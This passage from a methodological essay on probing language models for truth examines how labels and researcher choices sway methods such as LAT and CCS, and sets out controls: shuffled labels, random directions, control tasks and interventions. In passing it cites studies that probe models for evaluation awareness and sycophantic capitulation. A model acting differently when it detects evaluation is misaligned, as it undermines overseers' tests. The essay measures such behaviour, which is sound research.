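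But choosing between existing features also takes very few bits. Suppose a researcher fits LAT at 80 layers, and the top component tracks the pleasantness of an answer at 30 of them, popular belief at another 30, and truth at the remaining 20. Choosing among these three takes 1.6 bits, and choosing the sign takes one more. If her labels record what most people think, she will pick one of the popular-belief layers and call its direction truth. The defence is correct that all 80 directions came from the model, but she used the labels to choose which one to report.

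This can happen within a single layer too. When Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS from different seeds on prompts about Alice, nearly half of the probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies. Choosing between one of those probes and an accurate one takes a single bit. The argument from few bits therefore supports the claim that the model contains the reported feature, but gives very little support to the claim that this feature is truth.

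### Borrowing labels from easy questions

Labels for hard questions may not exist, but a researcher can often get labels for easy ones and use them to choose the layer, sign and settings. This works if the option that is best on the easy questions is also good, though not necessarily the best, on the hard ones.

The LAT results are encouraging. When Zou and colleagues used 25 science questions to choose the layer for TruthfulQA, they scored 2.2 to 5.9 points lower than with the best layer, depending on the model, but still beat standard scoring every time. Over 15 trials, however, the scores with the chosen layer had a standard deviation of about four points, compared with about one for the best layer. The layer chosen using the small labelled set evidently varied considerably between trials.

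The other evidence is mixed. For CCS and contrast PCA, performance on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to performance on Bob's hard ones. For disentanglement models, settings tuned on one dataset were only slightly better than random ones on another.

Easy questions don't help a researcher choose between two features that give the same answers to them. Suppose truth and popular belief give different answers to 4% of the easy questions. A random set of 25 then has a 0.96²⁵, or about 36%, chance of including none of those. If it includes none, both features fit the labels equally well, and the researcher's choice between them is arbitrary. She would do much better with 25 questions that most people get wrong but an expert can settle.

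If a researcher has questions at several levels of difficulty, she can make all her choices on the easiest and test them on the hardest that experts can still answer. A choice that fails this test is unlikely to work on questions experts can't answer. Success is weaker evidence, because a feature that tracks expert opinion would do well at every level experts can check.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining both kinds of method. In one version, they took up to 256 random directions or principal components and gave the most weight to those that did best on labelled comparisons of numbers. In another, they trained one probe with the CCS loss on the hard task and the labelled loss on the easy one. These combinations sometimes did better than either method alone, but none worked reliably across all their tests. They warn that without answers for the real task, a method's failure "may remain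 silent until the method fails catastrophically".

### Controls for what the labels did

A simple control, and often the most informative one, is to give a supervised method the same labels, as Shi and colleagues did with parsers. A researcher who used 25 labels to choose LAT's layer and sign can train a supervised probe on those 25. If the probe does as well as LAT on the hard questions, the unsupervised fit didn't help. If LAT does better, the unlabelled texts contributed something that the labels couldn't.

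Zou and colleagues come close to a comparison with a probe on five question-answering benchmarks, where they gave LAT no more examples than an ordinary prompt containing solved examples. LAT's average lead over the prompt ranged from 0.8 to 10.8 points. But a prompt and a probe use labels differently, so this result doesn't replace the comparison with a probe.

The supervised probe has to be a reasonable baseline. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that an ordinary least-squares probe with no penalty on its weights puts much of its weight on low-variance noise, along directions that don't faithfully move the model's output. With 25 labels and 8,192 dimensions, such a probe would be a weak baseline. A difference in means or a strongly penalised probe makes the comparison fairer.

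A commenter on Burns's post suggests keeping the labels for validation. The commenter argues that adding labels to the training should only help, but that anyone who needs them to get good performance should probably assume they are overfitting.

#### Random directions

To find out whether the fit mattered, a researcher can replace the fitted directions with random ones and keep everything else the same. For LAT, she would draw one random direction at each of the 80 layers, choose the sign and layer with the same labelled examples, and score the chosen direction on TruthfulQA. This tests whether almost any direction would have worked, given the same labels.

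It is important to give random directions the same help from labels as the method being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested how well ten random directions at every layer of six models separated evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations. Their AUROCs stayed near 0.5, but without sign correction the average would be near 0.5 in any case. The narrow spread around that average is better evidence, since it implies that individual directions rarely separated the prompts either way. Choosing the best sign and layer for the random directions would therefore give a higher AUROC. With 100 prompts of each kind, the best of 160 pure-noise options would reach about 0.61, still well below the 0.7 that the trained probes exceeded.

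#### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels tests whether they had any real connection with the result. The researcher randomly reassigns them, repeats every step that used them, and records the final score. If she does this B times, and c of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the P value is

(1 + c) / (1 + B)

so 99 shuffles can't give a value below 0.01. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) follows this pattern for supervised probes, rerunning the whole probing protocol on 20 fixed splits of the data under shuffled labels.

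An audit must repeat the search as well as the final test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found "activity" related to human emotions in a dead fish, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gets a similar result by checking every principal component of every layer in a network with random weights. Some components correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the usual 5% threshold. Among 160 meaningless components, about eight would be expected to pass that threshold by chance.

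LAT's fit never uses the labels, so shuffling them leaves all 80 directions unchanged and affects only the choice of sign and layer. The gap between the real score and the average shuffled score is what the labels contributed. Much of it will usually come from the sign, because about half of the shuffled runs should pick the wrong one. To isolate the effect of choosing the layer, an auditor can keep the real signs and shuffle only the labels used to choose the layer.

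Sometimes labels have to be shuffled within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to hidden states from different positions in a model's reasoning, to predict which states lead to success. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could score well by recognising only the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 of the paper's main probes outperform this control.

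#### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, knowledge of language doesn't help, and a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

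| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe could memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have done better on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

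*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is a memory test that doesn't resemble language, because it gives a word like "love" only one tag, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity.

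LAT can memorise little because it uses labels only to choose among 160 options. Control tasks matter more for the supervised probe in the comparison and for classifiers that combine many SAE latents.

### Controls for the researcher's choices

Planted distractors, such as Alice's opinion, test whether a method finds the intended feature or another prominent one. Zou and colleagues tested LAT this way by adding a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They report that LAT is less affected than the heuristic, but this depends on the token. On the 7B model, LAT's accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, a larger relative drop than the heuristic's (32.2% to 27.3%). At the middle token of "truthfulness", accuracy barely changed, from 52.4% to 51.8%. The two positions have similar accuracy on ordinary prompts, so only the distractor shows that the choice of token matters.

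If a method passes a distractor test, the researcher has ruled out only the distractors that somebody thought of, and only at the strength tested.

Fixing choices before seeing the data prevents a researcher from choosing by results. For LAT, she could commit to using the last token, the layer halfway through the model, and three easy questions written in advance to set the sign. Earlier papers may still have influenced these choices, but she can't have adjusted them to suit her own test.

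A researcher who can't justify a single choice in advance can report the results for every option. Zou and colleagues show the 7B model's accuracy at every layer. It stays high through nearly all the middle and late layers of the chat version but often declines in the base version, so the exact layer matters much more for the base version, and hardly at all for the chat version. The report should also give the accuracy for both signs of the direction. On a question with more than two answers, reversing the direction picks the answer with the lowest score, so the two accuracies needn't add up to 100%, and readers can't calculate one from the other.

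### What an intervention can and can't show

The controls so far all test how well a direction predicts something. An intervention is the only item on the list that tests whether the direction affects the model's output, by changing the activations along that direction and measuring the result.

A direction can predict a model's behavior significantly better than a shuffled-label control even if the model doesn't use it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will abandon its answer. On one small model, the direction scored 0.632, clearly better than with shuffled labels, but removing it changed nothing. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 on another model also had no effect. On a third model, removing a direction that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three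 models are too few to establish a score above which removal has an effect.

A change in behaviour also needs to be compared with the effects of other directions, because pushing a model's activations in any direction may change its answers. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users. They built it from the average difference between paired examples and compared it with 960 other directions, scaling each one to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The original direction had an effect of 4.23 on their scale.

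| Comparison directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the real one | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt with the order of each pair randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Beating the random directions shows that the effect isn't just due to a disturbance of that size, and beating those within the top components shows that it isn't just due to moving along directions in which activations vary a lot. The comparison with the rebuilt directions is harder to interpret, although it looks like the strictest test because they come from the same examples without a consistent record of which half is which. All four that beat the real direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly the same direction. Using more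 pairs wouldn't necessarily lower these cosines, because randomising shrinks the part along the real direction and the total length at about the same rate. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cosines along with the P value.

Suppose a direction passes all these checks, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model choose fewer misconceptions on TruthfulQA. We would expect this if the direction represents truth, but also if it represents caution or what a fact-checker would write, because both favour many of the same answers. The intervention measures how the direction affects the output. What the direction represents also depends on what normally moves the model's activations along it, which the intervention doesn't test because the experimenter moves them directly. Distinguishing these interpretations requires questions on which they predict different changes. For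 example, questions with blunt right answers and carefully hedged wrong answers can help separate truth from caution.

A failed intervention is ambiguous too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so removing one may change nothing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the information is necessary. For example, removing one of Roger's twenty perpendicular truth probes would leave nineteen. After removing a direction, a researcher should fit a new probe to what remains before concluding that the information is gone.

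The table lists the main ways labels and expectations enter, the claims each one weakens, the signs a reader might notice, and the controls that address it.

| Route | Claim weakened | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts or template built around the concept | Prominence | A new wording or set of texts changes the top feature | Planted distractors; results for every wording |
| Answers balanced using labels | No labels | Accuracy falls on unbalanced texts | Training on texts nobody has balanced |
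| Layer or token chosen with labels | No labels; meaning, if rivals peak elsewhere | The score drops at a layer fixed in advance | Results for all layers; the search repeated with shuffled labels |
| Settings or runs chosen with labels | No labels | The reported run is far above the median | All runs reported; a supervised probe with the same labels |
| Sign chosen with labels | No labels; meaning, if the sign reverses | Accuracy below chance when the sign carries over | One sign for all test sets; random directions under the same rule |
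| Latents picked by labels or by eye | Prominence | The latent fails on new texts | New texts; a shuffled search; a list of discarded latents |
| A flexible probe learns the task itself | Meaning | High accuracy on random tags | A control task |
| A name based on human answers | Meaning | A rival concept fits the same examples | Questions on which the rivals disagree |
| A direction described as something the model uses | Meaning | Removing or adding it changes nothing | Interventions compared with other directions; a refitted probe |
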